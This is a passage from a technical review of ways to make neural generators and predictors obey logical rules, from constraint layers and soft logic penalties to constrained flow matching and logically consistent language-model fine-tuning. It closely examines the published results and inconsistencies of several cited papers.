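Semantic loss uses the same total, 0.582, but only to calculate a penalty. The layer also solves the problem semantic loss has with uncertain predictions. For a patient equally likely to have come as an emergency or by appointment, the layer gives each of the two valid answers a probability of 0.5, so every sample is valid instead of only half.

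The rule holds because c is 0 for any invalid output, so p is also 0 whatever the network computes. Z must not be zero, so at least one valid output needs a positive probability. The program must also be able to compute Z. Ahmed and colleagues represent both the probabilities and the rule as circuits. If the two circuits divide the columns into groups in compatible ways, computing Z takes time proportional to the product of the circuits' sizes. This is practical only when the circuit for the rule is reasonably small.

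The experiments tested the layer on prediction tasks, not on generating records. On the Warcraft maps, all routes were valid with the layer, compared with 61.2% from a network trained with semantic loss. The share of routes that exactly matched the correct answer was 78.2% with the layer and 59.4% with semantic loss. In the sushi task, all of the layer's rankings were valid, but only 20.8% were entirely correct.

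Ahmed and colleagues say that MultiplexNet would need trillions of alternatives for the route task. But their own layer works with true-or-false labels and cannot enforce an inequality between two measurements.

Other designs call a separate program. The survey *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (2022) describes NESTER, which passes the network's outputs to a constraint program that can handle both categories and numbers. *Casper* (2026) aims for a layer that guarantees categorical outputs comply with the rules. Other systems use a solver to assemble outputs. For text, there is a separate proof for token masking.

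### Validity, realism and usefulness

Only experiments can show whether valid records are also realistic and useful. Stoian and colleagues ran such experiments in 2024 on five generators published between 2017 and 2022: WGAN, TableGAN, CTGAN, TVAE and GOGGLE. They used six tables, which covered phishing websites, intensive-care patients, loans, credit lines, faults in steel plates and the popularity of news articles.

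Without the layer, more than half of the records were invalid in 16 of the 30 combinations of generator and table. All of WGAN's loan records were invalid, compared with only 3.0% of TVAE's website records. With the layer, the researchers measured no violations. The theorem already implied this result, so the test mainly confirmed that the code worked.

The researchers also measured the quality of the synthetic records by utility and detection. For utility, they trained classifiers on synthetic records and tested them on real ones. The table below gives the average F1 score, which is 1 for a classifier that finds every case without false alarms. For detection, they trained other classifiers to tell synthetic records from real ones. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 if a classifier cannot tell them apart and 1 if it separates them perfectly. "Trained with layer"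 means the layer was part of the generator during training, and "added later" means it only corrected the output of an already trained generator.

| Generator | Utility: no layer | Trained with layer | Added later | Detection: no layer | Trained with layer | Added later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGAN | 0.463 | 0.483 | 0.462 | 0.954 | 0.934 | 0.946 |
| TableGAN | 0.330 | 0.375 | 0.328 | 0.926 | 0.917 | 0.922 |
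| CTGAN | 0.517 | 0.516 | 0.512 | 0.920 | 0.919 | 0.926 |
| TVAE | 0.497 | 0.507 | 0.495 | 0.892 | 0.898 | 0.902 |
| GOGGLE | 0.344 | 0.409 | 0.348 | 0.943 | 0.937 | 0.942 |

The paper's abstract reports improvements of up to 6.5% in utility and detection. The 6.5% is GOGGLE's gain in utility, which rose from 0.344 to 0.409, or 6.5 percentage points. The largest average gain in detection, on a different score, was 3.1 points. Training with the layer improved 28 of the 30 reported averages, though often only slightly.

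Adding the layer to an already trained generator made little difference to quality. Of the 30 averages, 17 improved, 12 got worse and one stayed the same, and none changed by more than 0.015. Training with the layer in place, which lets the network adapt to the corrections, produced larger gains. Adding the layer afterwards is still useful to someone who cannot retrain a generator, because it gives the same validity guarantee.

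Some of those gains also depended on choosing a good column order. The researchers selected an order for each generator and table, a choice that the unconstrained generators did not have. With a random order, three of the five generators had a lower average F1 score for utility than they did without any layer (0.453 versus 0.463 for WGAN). The theorem holds for every order, so a designer can tune the order for quality without risking validity.

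Even with the layer, the average detection AUC was about 0.9 or higher for every generator, so a classifier could usually distinguish a valid synthetic record from a real one.

Clipping can also place too many records on the edge of the permitted region, as Upreti and Belle found with chemical data. Stoian and colleagues checked for this by counting the records in a narrow band around the boundary of one rule in each of three tables. For steel plates, 68.4% of real records lay in the band. The average was 16.9% for generators without the layer and 64.2% for those trained with it, so clipping made the data more realistic in this case. In the medical table, about 60% of real records lay near the boundary of the haemoglobin rule, but only 7.7% of GOGGLE's records did, even with the layer.

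Enforcing more rules does not necessarily make a synthetic table more useful, and removing violations can make it less useful. Stoian and Giunchiglia's new layer had a higher F1 score than the 2024 one in 13 of 20 cases, but they found no statistically significant difference on two other measures of utility. Removing invalid records by rejection sampling lowered the F1 score in 17 of 20 cases compared with leaving them in.

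A guarantee also covers only what the rule states, so a model can satisfy the rule and still be wrong. In one of Hoernle and colleagues' tests, a network sorted photographs into 100 classes that belonged to 20 broader groups, such as trees. The rule required the network to assign a high probability, for example 95%, to one of the groups. MultiplexNet met this rule for every image, compared with 85.8% of images for a network trained with a penalty. It chose the correct group for 85.4% of the images and assigned the high probability to a wrong group for the other 14.6%.

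Hard constraints can make a mistaken rule more harmful. Hoernle and colleagues give the example of a rule that dogs have four legs, which fails for a photograph that does not show the legs. The hospital could make a similar mistake by requiring haemoglobin levels of at least 5 grams per decilitre, although a few severely anaemic patients have lower levels. A generator trained with a penalty might still produce some of these lower values, but a constraint layer would raise them all to 5.

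## Experiments that vary the design and weight of soft rules

A constraint layer enforces its rules whatever the network has learned, but the effect of a soft constraint can depend on how the designer writes the rule, how large the logic weight λ is, and when in training that weight takes effect. Upreti and Belle varied these choices in the LTN-GAN on four tasks small enough to run on a laptop. They concluded that rich, hierarchical rules and gradual schedules work best, but many of the numbers in their tables are evidence against this.

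### Logic Tensor Networks

The LTN-GAN takes its rules from Logic Tensor Networks (LTNs), a general method for training neural networks on logical formulas. *Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2022) describes the method's language, Real Logic, in which every symbol stands for numbers or for a function of numbers. A constant such as "patient 17" becomes a list of measurements, and a predicate such as "is anaemic" becomes a function, often a neural network, that returns a truth degree between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the networks to raise the truth degrees of the formulas.

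*Logic Tensor Networks for Semantic Image Interpretation* (2017) uses a method that tolerates exceptions by design. It scores a "for all" rule, such as "every cat has a tail", by averaging over the examples, so a tailless cat lowers the score a little. The rule effectively means "normally, every cat has a tail". This suits a description of the world, but it suits a generator less well when the designer wants every record to obey the rule.

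An exponent in the 2017 paper's formula determines the kind of average. Recent work on LTNs usually uses two power means, one for each quantifier. The usual formula for "for all" takes the power mean of the degrees' shortfalls from 1, then subtracts the result from 1. The formula for "there exists" takes the power mean of the degrees. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) gives these formulas, and *sLTN* (2026), a software library, uses the same pair by default, with exponent 2.

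The LTN-GAN paper prints the usual formulas for "for all" and "there exists" the other way round, which makes "for all" lenient towards violations and "there exists" stricter. If a quarter of the points lie fully inside a region and the rest fully outside it, the usual formula gives "some point lies in this region" a degree of truth of 0.5, and the printed one gives 0.13.

An appendix to the same paper describes the quantifiers as "min-like" for universal rules and "max-like" for existential ones, which fits the usual pairing. But the paper describes a plain mean for the Gaussian task, so it is unclear from the text which formula produced the scores on the other tasks.

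### The four tasks and the combined loss

Three of the tasks consist of points in a plane. The fourth uses MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits.

| Task | What the generator should produce | Rules | Logic satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Points scattered around the origin with a standard deviation of 1 | Every point lies within a range and near the centre | 0.916 |
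| Grid | Tight clusters at the four centres of a two-by-two grid | Every point lies near a centre, and every cell contains a point | 0.823 |
| Ring | Points on two concentric rings | Both rings contain points in similar numbers, close to the ideal radii, with none in the gap | 0.817 |
| MNIST | Images of requested digits | The image shows the right digit and has a plausible shape and brightness | 0.978 |

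The generator minimises the sum

α × GAN loss + λ × (1 − S) + β × auxiliary loss.

S is the logic satisfaction, a weighted average of the truth degrees of all the rules. The auxiliary loss applies only to MNIST, where it measures how well a classifier recognises the requested digit. The designer sets α, β and λ.

On Ring, the program also adjusts the weight of each rule inside S. It raises the weight if the rule's truth degree is below 0.3 and lowers the weight if it is above 0.8. With an adjustment rate of 0.1, for example, the program multiplies the weight of a rule at 0.2 by 1.10 and the weight of a rule at 0.9 by 0.95. It then blends the new weight with the old one to avoid sudden jumps.

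The logic weight λ starts low so that the generator can first learn the data. On the Gaussian task it rises in a straight line from 0.05 to 0.30 over the first 80 of 100 passes through the data. For the other tasks, Upreti and Belle give three different schedules in three parts of the paper:

| Task | Main text | Appendix on the setup | Appendix on the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.05 to 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.30 |
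| Grid | Constant | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 2.0 |
| Ring | 2 to 10 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.01 to 0.2 |
| MNIST | Constant at 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.25 | 0.1 to 0.5 |

So the final weight on Ring could be 0.2, 0.5 or 10. The printed losses don't show which is correct. On the three point tasks, the total loss minus the GAN loss should equal λ(1 − S). Solving for λ gives 0.43 on Gaussian and 3.3 on Grid, neither of which matches any of the schedules. On Ring the two printed losses are identical, which would make λ zero. The losses and satisfaction scores may come from different batches, which could explain some of the mismatch. Even so, these results can't establish what a particular value of λ achieves on Grid, Ring or MNIST.

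### What the satisfaction scores measure

The four scores are aggregated truth degrees, not satisfaction rates. The Gaussian task shows how far the two can diverge, because its predicates are simple formulas:

InRange = σ(3 − m) and GaussianShape = exp(−½(r/2.5)²).

Here m is the larger of the point's two coordinates, ignoring signs, r is its distance from the origin, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the haemoglobin predicate. At the origin, GaussianShape is 1 and InRange is σ(3), or about 0.953. No point can score higher on the conjunction, so a generator that placed every point at the origin would get the best possible score.

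The LTN-GAN's score of 0.916 is higher than correct data would get. By calculation from the two formulas, points drawn from the target distribution score about 0.74 on average, or 0.86 if the two predicates are averaged instead of multiplied. This suggests that the LTN-GAN's points lie too close to the centre. The other measurements are consistent with this. The error in the standard deviation was 0.719 for the LTN-GAN and 0.175 for the plain GAN. If the LTN-GAN's error was the same in both directions, its points had a standard deviation of about 0.49 instead of 1.

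The reported Grid score of 0.823 is hard to reproduce, even assuming perfect output. If every point lies on target and each cell holds a quarter of the points, the usual formulas give an overall score of 0.60 and the printed ones give 0.31, assuming an exponent of 2, all-or-nothing degrees and equal rule weights. The reported score must therefore reflect a different exponent, unequal weights or predicates that give partial credit to points outside their cells.

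Some of the predicates are neural networks that train together with the generator, and in the published algorithm both reduce the same loss. A predicate network can reduce this loss by giving higher truth degrees to whatever the generator produces, even if the output doesn't improve. For MNIST, one passage describes the digit predicates as trained on real images and then fixed, which would avoid this problem, but another describes them as training with the generator.

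Counts that don't use the truth degrees are safer evidence than logic satisfaction scores, which can change little even when the output changes a lot. On Ring, removing the rules cut the share of points near a ring from 0.970 to 0.462, but logic satisfaction fell only from 0.817 to 0.702. On Grid, where the rules require every cell to contain points, a faster schedule cut cell coverage from 0.638 to 0.179, but satisfaction fell only from 0.823 to 0.802.

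### Plain GANs without a score

The main results table lists the plain GANs' logic satisfaction as "N/A", but the ablation tables, which compare versions of the system with parts removed or changed, list it as 0.000. A true zero is impossible on the Gaussian task because both predicates are positive everywhere. If the plain GAN's output were roughly bell-shaped, its reported mean and standard deviation would give a score of around 0.7. The zeros almost certainly stand for missing measurements, so the tables don't show how much the LTN-GAN raised logic satisfaction over a plain GAN.

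The missing scores may also have distorted the quality comparison. On the Gaussian task, Upreti and Belle define statistical quality as

1/(1 + error in the mean + error in the standard deviation).

This formula reproduces the printed value for all five versions of the LTN-GAN. For the plain GAN, with errors of 0.641 and 0.175, it gives 0.551, which is better than the full LTN-GAN's 0.465. The printed value for the plain GAN is 0.165, which is 0.3 times 0.551 after rounding.

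The paper describes a penalty that lowers another quality measure, Gaussian adherence, when logic satisfaction is low. A factor of 0.3 would be consistent with such a penalty, and the plain GAN's logic satisfaction of 0.000 would have triggered it. The paper's main comparison averages statistical quality and Gaussian adherence, giving the LTN-GAN 0.470 and the plain GAN 0.183. Removing the factor from statistical quality alone would raise the plain GAN's average to about 0.38. If the factor also reduced its Gaussian adherence, removing it from both measures would raise the average to 0.61, above every version of the LTN-GAN.

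### Removing the rules

A cleaner test of the rules would compare the LTN-GAN with a version that lacks them but is otherwise the same. The ablations include such versions:

| Task and measure | Full LTN-GAN | Rules removed | Plain GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, logic satisfaction | 0.916 | 0.916 | Not measured |
| Gaussian, combined quality | 0.470 | 0.451 | 0.183 |
| Grid, points on target out of 1,000 | 1,000 | 57 | 607 |
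| Ring, adherence to the rings | 0.970 | 0.462 | 0.524 |
| MNIST, quality | 0.395 | 0.392 | 0.360 |

On the Gaussian task, removing the rules left logic satisfaction unchanged to three decimals. Upreti and Belle explain that this version still benefits from reasoning over the soft predicates, even without explicit formulas. Either the experiment did not fully remove the logic, as their explanation implies, or the rules had no visible effect on the score they were supposed to raise.

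The rules had a large effect on Grid, but the size of that effect is uncertain. The model put 1,000 points on target with rules and only 57 without them. A plain GAN that never had any logic put 607 on target, so it must differ from the version without rules in something besides the rules. The version without rules had a logic satisfaction of exactly 0.500, which is about what an untrained predicate network with a sigmoid output would return for any point.

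That improvement came with lower coverage, 0.638 against the plain GAN's 0.745, although the paper's text says the logic-driven versions achieved complete coverage. The coverage figures are also puzzling because the paper defines coverage as the share of grid positions that contain at least one point, and with four positions a single run can give only 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

The results on Ring are the best evidence that the rules help. Adherence was near 0.5 in both comparison models and 0.970 with the rules. The plain GAN generated no points on the outer ring, while the LTN-GAN generated 188. Some of the gain may come from extra safeguards rather than the logic loss. One appendix describes these safeguards for training with logic on Ring and MNIST, which include restoring one of the last 20 saved generators whenever rule satisfaction drops suddenly.

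On MNIST, the rules made almost no difference. The full system scored 0.035 higher in quality than the plain GAN, and 0.032 of that gain remained without the rules. Removing the hand-made digit templates that the program blends into the generated images had a larger effect, lowering quality from 0.395 to 0.367 and digit recognition from 0.725 to 0.685. Logic satisfaction stayed at 0.977, so it barely reflected the drop in legibility.

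### Simpler rules, faster schedules and larger weights

Upreti and Belle write that overly simple rules reduce balance on the Ring task and that versions with a progressive schedule consistently do better. Their Ring results contradict the claim about balance:

| Version | Adherence | Balance | Logic satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 0.970 | 0.785 | 0.817 |
| Equal instead of hierarchical weights | 0.970 | 0.900 | 0.826 |
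| No progressive phases | 0.922 | 0.895 | 0.856 |
| Simple rules | 0.960 | 0.929 | 0.824 |

Balance is 1 when both rings hold the same number of points. The full design had the worst balance of the four, with 291 points on the inner ring and 188 on the outer one. The simple rules put 258 on the inner ring and 224 on the outer one. Upreti and Belle also note that the simple rules match or surpass the complex ones on balance.

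Gradual schedules had mixed results across the three tasks. Progressive phases raised adherence on Ring from 0.922 to 0.970 but lowered balance and logic satisfaction. On Grid, coverage was 0.638 with the default schedule, 0.179 with a faster one and 0.445 with a slower one. On the Gaussian task, the faster schedule had the highest combined quality of the three schedules, at 0.488, and the slower one had the lowest, at 0.400.

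Stronger enforcement improved combined quality on the Gaussian task from 0.470 to 0.598. On MNIST, the weak, default and strong settings scored 0.391, 0.395 and 0.398. Upreti and Belle do not give the values of λ for these settings. They report that strong enforcement often reduces variety. The Grid results are consistent with this, with coverage falling from 0.638 to 0.591. However, coverage on MNIST was 0.069 at both the weak and the strong setting, and the spread of the Gaussian points moved slightly closer to the target.

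These tables give one figure for each version, without repeated runs or error bars. A GAN's results can vary considerably with the random seed, so differences such as 0.395 against 0.392 are not evidence of a real difference between versions. The jump in ring adherence is probably too large to be chance. The differences in balance are harder to judge, because they are too big to come from sampling a few hundred points, but another training run might produce a different split between the rings.

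### Logic-Guided Vector Fields

*Logic-Guided Vector Fields for Constrained Generative Modeling* (Baheri, 2026) applied soft rules to flow matching, a method related to diffusion. A flow-matching model moves a random starting point through space as an artificial time t runs from 0 to 1. The network determines the point's velocity at each position and time, and the point's final position is the sample.

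Training uses pairs of a random start and a real example. The program picks a time t and finds the point on the straight line between them,

x_t = (1 − t) × start + t × example.

The network learns to output the velocity "example − start" at that point. Baheri adds a logic loss, λ_max × t × ℓ(x_t), where ℓ measures how far x_t violates the rule. For example, if the rule is that a point's coordinates a and b must satisfy a + b ≥ 0, ℓ is the larger of 0 and −(a + b). The factor t makes violations count more towards the end of the path.

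As printed, this logic loss cannot train the network, because it is computed at points that don't depend on the network's output. For example, the point halfway between a start of (−3, 0) and an example of (2, 0.5) is (−0.5, 0.25), which violates the rule by 0.25 whatever velocity the network outputs. Changing the network's parameters doesn't change the loss, so its gradient with respect to them is zero, however large λ_max is. The loss could work if the program measured violations at positions the network produced, but neither the formula nor the printed algorithm does that.

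During sampling, the method's other component subtracts a multiple η of the gradient of ℓ from the velocity from t = 0.3 onwards, which pushes an invalid point towards the permitted region. The multiple grows with the square of the time elapsed since 0.3 and reaches η_max at the end. For the rule a + b ≥ 0 and η_max = 1, the push can raise a + b by at most about 0.47 in total if the learned velocity stays the same. The rule is still a soft constraint, because a point that would otherwise have ended with a + b below about −0.47 remains invalid.

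Baheri tested the method on three rules in the plane, generating 2,000 samples for each model. The half-plane rule is the one above. The ring rule requires a distance from the origin between 1.5 and 2.8, and the obstacle rule excludes three circles. The table gives the violation rates:

| Rule | Plain flow matching | With the logic loss | With the logic loss and the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
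| Half-plane | 2.20% | 2.00% | 0.40% |
| Ring | 5.65% | 3.45% | 1.20% |
| Three obstacles | 1.70% | 2.50% | 0.70% |

With the logic loss alone, half-plane violations fell from 44 samples to 40, a difference that chance could easily explain. Obstacle violations rose from 34 to 50. Baheri attributes the rise to the complicated shape of the loss when several separate regions are forbidden. The correction during sampling reduced violations by at least 65% in every case compared with the logic loss alone.

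A separate test on the half-plane rule, averaged over three runs, tested the two components separately and together. Violations were 0.50% with plain flow matching, 0.20% with the logic loss alone, 0.10% with the correction alone and 0.02% with both. With a similar rule on 100 columns, 14.8% of samples from plain flow matching broke the rule. The logic loss reduced this to 3.2%, and the correction reduced it to 0.1%. On 50 columns the logic loss helped much less, reducing violations from 9.1% to 7.0%.

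Baheri also varied λ_max. Violations of the half-plane rule fell from 1.78% at λ_max = 0 to 0.20% at 10 and to zero at 20 and above. This is the clearest published trend for a logic weight in these experiments, but λ_max should have no effect under the loss as printed, so the code may differ from the formula.

Variation between experiments is another possible cause. On the same half-plane rule, plain flow matching has a violation rate of 2.20% in the main results, 1.78% in the test of λ_max and 0.50% in the test of components. With the logic loss alone, the rate is 2.00% in the main results and 0.20% in the other two tests, although the main experiments used values of λ_max between 10 and 15. The paper does not explain these gaps, which are larger than most of the effects it attributes to the logic loss.

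The correction did not always preserve fidelity. Baheri measured the distance between the generated and target distributions with maximum mean discrepancy, for which lower is better. With both components, the discrepancy fell from 0.00089 to 0.00029 on the half-plane and from 0.00135 to 0.00051 on the ring, but it roughly doubled on the obstacles, from 0.00040 to 0.00082. Pushing points out of the three circular obstacles made more points valid but moved the overall distribution further from its target.

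### When the gap is too small for the penalty

In their August 2026 follow-up, Upreti and Belle tested the LTN-GAN's penalty with ten random seeds and counted how often the output met each ordering rule. The data were energies of molecules (the Alchemy table) and metal complexes (the tmQM table). Compared with a generator without rules, the penalty raised the share of outputs in the right order from 49% to 58% on Alchemy and from 53% to 59% on tmQM.

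They attribute the small gains to the shape of the predicate. In the haemoglobin example with a width of 0.5, if the maximum is half a gram below the minimum, raising it by 0.1 gram increases the truth degree by about 0.04, which gives training a clear direction. If the maximum is ten grams too low, the same change increases the degree by less than a billionth, so training gets almost no signal even though the violation is much worse.

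A wider predicate would give those records a useful signal but would barely distinguish a small positive gap from a small negative one. How difficult this problem is depends on the data, and Upreti and Belle measure it with the resolution ratio R, the standard deviation of the most variable column in the rule divided by the standard deviation of the gap. They show that if a generator has matched the distribution of each column but not the relation between the columns, the share of samples with a useful signal is proportional to 1/R.

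For one of the energy rules, R is about 90,000. Training used 1,000 steps of 256 samples each, so only a few of the 256,000 samples would have carried a useful signal about that rule. A larger λ would amplify that signal without adding more such samples.

The same experiments varied where the predicate is used in training. Using it to weight the discriminator's loss gave 51% correct orderings on Alchemy, close to the 49% without rules. Feeding the truth degree to the discriminator as an extra input gave only 14%. On tmQM, these two designs gave 55% and 29%. Adding a correct rule with a sensible predicate can therefore produce a worse generator than using no rules.

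A penalty can also interfere with the rest of the task. In another experiment, again over ten seeds, Upreti and Belle asked for complete records with a chosen value in one column. Validity here is the share of records that met all of the table's rules, and target error is the average distance from the requested value, measured in standard deviations.

| Dataset | Validity without rules | Validity with the penalty | Target error without rules | Target error with the penalty |
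|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alchemy | 8.9% | 1.9% | 0.067 | 0.349 |
| tmQM | 26.9% | 3.6% | 0.065 | 0.253 |
| Transition1x (reaction energies) | 66.2% | 79.7% | 0.053 | 0.124 |

The penalty lowered validity on two of the three datasets and made the target error two to five times as large on all three. Validity rose on Transition1x, but this gain is uncertain because validity without rules had a standard deviation of 23.5 percentage points across seeds. Transition1x has the lowest resolution ratios of the three, around 1,000, which fits the explanation, but three datasets are too few to confirm it.

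These repeated runs show that the effect of a soft rule depends on the dataset and on where the designer attaches the predicate. The evidence on the logic weight is much weaker, because the LTN-GAN's λ values are uncertain on three of its four tasks and Baheri's trend does not follow from the printed loss. The advice to prefer richer rules and gradual schedules is still unsupported, since it is based on single runs that often contradict it.

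## Tests after the data, the rule or the model changes

The LTN-GAN and the flow-matching models were tested with the same rule and the same kind of data as in training. But in use, the hospital might start treating a different group of patients, add a rule to its table, or train its generator further on new records. If a model stops following the rules after such a change, someone has to tune it again.

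### New inputs from the same source

The mildest change is a new input from the same source as the training data. *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* covers this case with NeSySy, a program that creates artificial tasks and their rules. In the main experiments, a network receives ten numbers and predicts 15 yes-or-no values. The rule is a random list of clauses such as "value 2 is yes, or value 7 is no, or value 11 is yes". Each clause excludes one eighth of all combinations, so more clauses make the rule stricter.

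These are prediction tasks with one correct answer per input, so they do not test variety or fidelity.

The researchers started from a plain network that predicts each value separately and tried three ways to improve it. The first uses a solver to flip the fewest values needed to satisfy the rule. The second uses CCN+, a constraint layer for true-or-false rules, to correct the values one by one in a fixed order. The third is a sequential model that does not receive the rule but predicts the values one after another, so each prediction can depend on the earlier ones. The solver and the layer exclude violations by design. The table gives the violation rates of the plain network and the sequential model, and each method's gain in accuracy over the plain network.

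| Clauses per value | Violations, plain network | Violations, sequential model | Gain, constraint layer | Gain, solver | Gain, sequential model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.5% | 1.1% | +1.0% | +3.9% | +7.5% |
| 3 | 8.7% | 0.4% | 0.0% | +2.9% | +6.2% |
| 4 | 4.0% | 0.0% | −1.6% | +1.6% | +3.1% |

Enforcement helped most at about two clauses per value, where the plain network was least accurate. Looser rules exclude few answers, and very tight rules leave few to choose from. Among 3,000 examples, NeSySy produced about 75 distinct answers with two clauses per value and only about 15 with four. This makes the sequential model's perfect record on the tightest rule less impressive.

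The gains also depended on the amount of training data. With two clauses per value, the solver's gain fell from 6.1% with 400 training examples to 1.7% with 16,000. The constraint layer gained 0.8% with 80 examples but lost 1.3% with 16,000. The sequential model still gained 3.9% with the largest training set.

NeSySy does not yet have a sequential model for rules about numbers. The solver reduced the average error by 3% to 5%. Stoian and Giunchiglia's Disjunctive Refinement Layer increased that error by 38% at two clauses per value, and its preparation step timed out on tighter rules.

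In a separate test, networks learned only from yes-or-no answers about a formula, not from the values inside it. DeepProbLog, which calculates the answer from the formula, beat a plain network mainly when the formula was moderately tight, and its advantage shrank as the networks became deeper. Explicit rules thus helped most with little data, small networks and moderately tight rules. An expressive network with enough valid examples could learn true-or-false rules by itself.

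In all these tests, the new inputs came from the same distribution as the training inputs, and the researchers trained a new network for each task. The results therefore do not show how one trained network performs on a different kind of data. The researchers also did not test penalty losses.

### Rewarding valid puzzle solutions

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints-Guided Diffusion Reasoner for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, took networks trained on one dataset and applied them to another. Their system, DDReasoner, is a diffusion model that completes puzzles. In sudoku, it keeps the given digits, fills the empty cells with random noise and removes the noise in 20 steps. A solver or search program supplies any answers missing from the training data before training and is not used afterwards.

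Training begins with solved puzzles. At this stage a grid with one wrong digit has only a small error, although it breaks the rules. A second stage therefore uses reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a reward more likely. A valid solution earns 1 and anything else earns 0. For each puzzle, the program generates a group of 64 to 256 solutions and scores each one as

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

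If 16 of 64 grids are valid, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each valid grid scores +1.73 and each invalid one −0.58. If no grid is valid, every reward equals the average and the puzzle provides no signal. The reward can therefore help only once the network occasionally solves a puzzle.

The table shows the share of valid solutions on new puzzles of the same kind. Most of the sudoku puzzles and all of the mazes have only one solution, so any valid answer to them is also the correct one. The middle column is a control in which the network received more supervised training instead of the reward.

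| Task | First stage only | More supervised training | With the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, 29 to 37 clues | 78.2% | 82.8% | 97.8% |
| Sudoku, 17 clues | 8.0% | 9.5% | 18.3% |
| Sudoku, several solutions | 96.3% | 97.2% | 100% |
| Mazes, 20 by 20 | 43.3% | 58.4% | 100% |
| Paths through a small grid | 74.5% | 74.8% | 80.1% |

The reward improved every result, but nothing in the procedure prevents an invalid output. On 17-clue puzzles, the network with the reward solved 99.0% of those in its training set but only 18.3% of new ones.

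### The same rules on unfamiliar puzzles

The rules of sudoku don't depend on the number of clues, so a network that has learned them should still produce valid solutions when that number changes. Zhang and colleagues used their other datasets to test the reward-trained network that had learned from puzzles with 29 to 37 clues. It solved 99.0% of the puzzles in the dataset with 31 to 42 clues, but only 0.02% of the 17-clue puzzles.

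Part of that drop comes from the difficulty of 17-clue puzzles, since even a network trained on them solved few new ones. Difficulty does not explain the result on puzzles with several solutions, which have 34 or 35 clues, well within the range the transferred network was trained on. A network trained on these puzzles always produced a valid grid, while the transferred network did so for only 23.6% of them.

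Results on mazes depended on the training data in a similar way. A network trained on 20-by-20 mazes solved 98.2% of 10-by-10 mazes with the reward and 51.1% without it. Networks tested on larger mazes than they were trained on did worse. One trained on 5-by-5 mazes solved about a third of 10-by-10 mazes with the reward and 4.6% without it, and one trained on 10-by-10 mazes solved about half of 20-by-20 mazes with the reward and 12.6% without it.

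These are stronger tests of persistence than comparing the LTN-GAN's results across datasets, because the LTN-GAN had a separate generator for each dataset. The tests show that a network can follow a rule almost perfectly on one dataset and break it most of the time on another.

### Language models and unseen facts

Language models can break logical rules by contradicting themselves. Richardson and colleagues found that current pre-trained models did poorly on tests of negation, mutual exclusivity and consistency, and that larger models sometimes satisfied a rule less often than smaller ones. In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) tried to correct such contradictions by fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset.

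The fine-tuning applied semantic loss to the model's answers to yes-or-no questions. Suppose the model answers "yes" with probability 0.9 when asked whether a daffodil is a flower, and with probability 0.6 when asked whether it is mortal. The rule "if it is a flower, it is mortal" fails only if the answers are "yes" and then "no", which has probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The rule therefore holds with probability 0.64, and the loss is −ln 0.64, or about 0.45. The fine-tuning used no other loss, so there was no weight to set between the logic loss and ordinary text prediction.

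The training facts were about seven subjects, such as the albatross and the daffodil. The test used 12,636 facts about 85 other subjects, mostly animals and plants. The table shows results for Llama 2, a language model with seven billion parameters. The three middle columns give the share of applicable rules that the model's own answers satisfied. "Negation" requires opposite answers to a statement and its negation. "Reverse implication" means that a model that denies a rule's conclusion must also deny its premise.

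| Fine-tuning | Implication | Negation | Reverse implication | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 52.3 |
| Facts without rules | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 116.9 |
| Negation rule only | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 62.2 |
| Implication rule only | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 67.2 |
| Both rules | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 62.2 |

Training on both rules improved all three kinds of consistency on the new subjects. Calanzone and colleagues, who tested a smaller model on the same facts, suspect that such transfer depends on how similar the training and test facts are.

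Fine-tuning also raised perplexity on ordinary text from 52.3 to 62.2, an increase of 19%, although the paper describes fluency as unharmed. For the newer Llama 3.1, the paper's table lists perplexity as exactly 78.22 both before and after fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether it was measured again.

Transfer to a more distant set of facts was uneven. In one test, the model learned from rules about broad classes such as "dog" and "boat", then answered questions about 432 of their subtypes. Implication consistency rose from 0.63 to 0.80 and negation consistency from 0.26 to 0.42, but reverse implication consistency fell from 0.84 to 0.59.

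Another test used chains of scientific statements from the EntailmentBank collection. The implication-trained model scored 0.98 at every chain length, while the original model's score fell from 0.87 on the shortest chains to about 0.6 on longer ones. But when the permitted answers were "yes" and "no", the implication-trained model answered "yes" to 2,557 of the 2,635 statements and "no" to none. A model that always answers "yes" can never break an implication, so the high score is weak evidence that it learned to reason. The model trained on both rules used both answers and scored about 0.69 at every length, below the original model on short chains and above it on longer ones.

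Changing the answer words could also undo what a model had learned. Fine-tuning used two pairs of answer words, apparently "true/false" and "yes/no". The model trained only on negation had a negation consistency of 0.92 and 1.00 on the new subjects with those pairs, but 0.01 and 0.00 with "correct/incorrect" and "right/wrong". The model trained on both rules varied much less, scoring between 0.76 and 0.91 across the four pairs.

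### A new rule

Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Calanzone and colleagues edited a rule after training and measured how well the model followed the new version. The closest evidence is in the table for Llama 2, which shows how models trained on one kind of rule did on another. Training on the negation rule raised the reverse implication score from 0.48 to 0.68 but cut the implication score from 0.45 to 0.14. Training on the implication rule almost eliminated negation consistency, and the resulting model gave the same answer to a statement and its negation about 99% of the time.

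Calanzone and colleagues therefore advise practitioners to train on the rules the application will need, and on all of them together when in doubt. This works only if the rules are known in advance.

Following several rules at once is also harder than following one. In another NeSySy experiment, the inputs fell into as many as five regions, each with its own rule for the outputs. The plain network's violations increased with the number of regions, even though its training data covered all of them.

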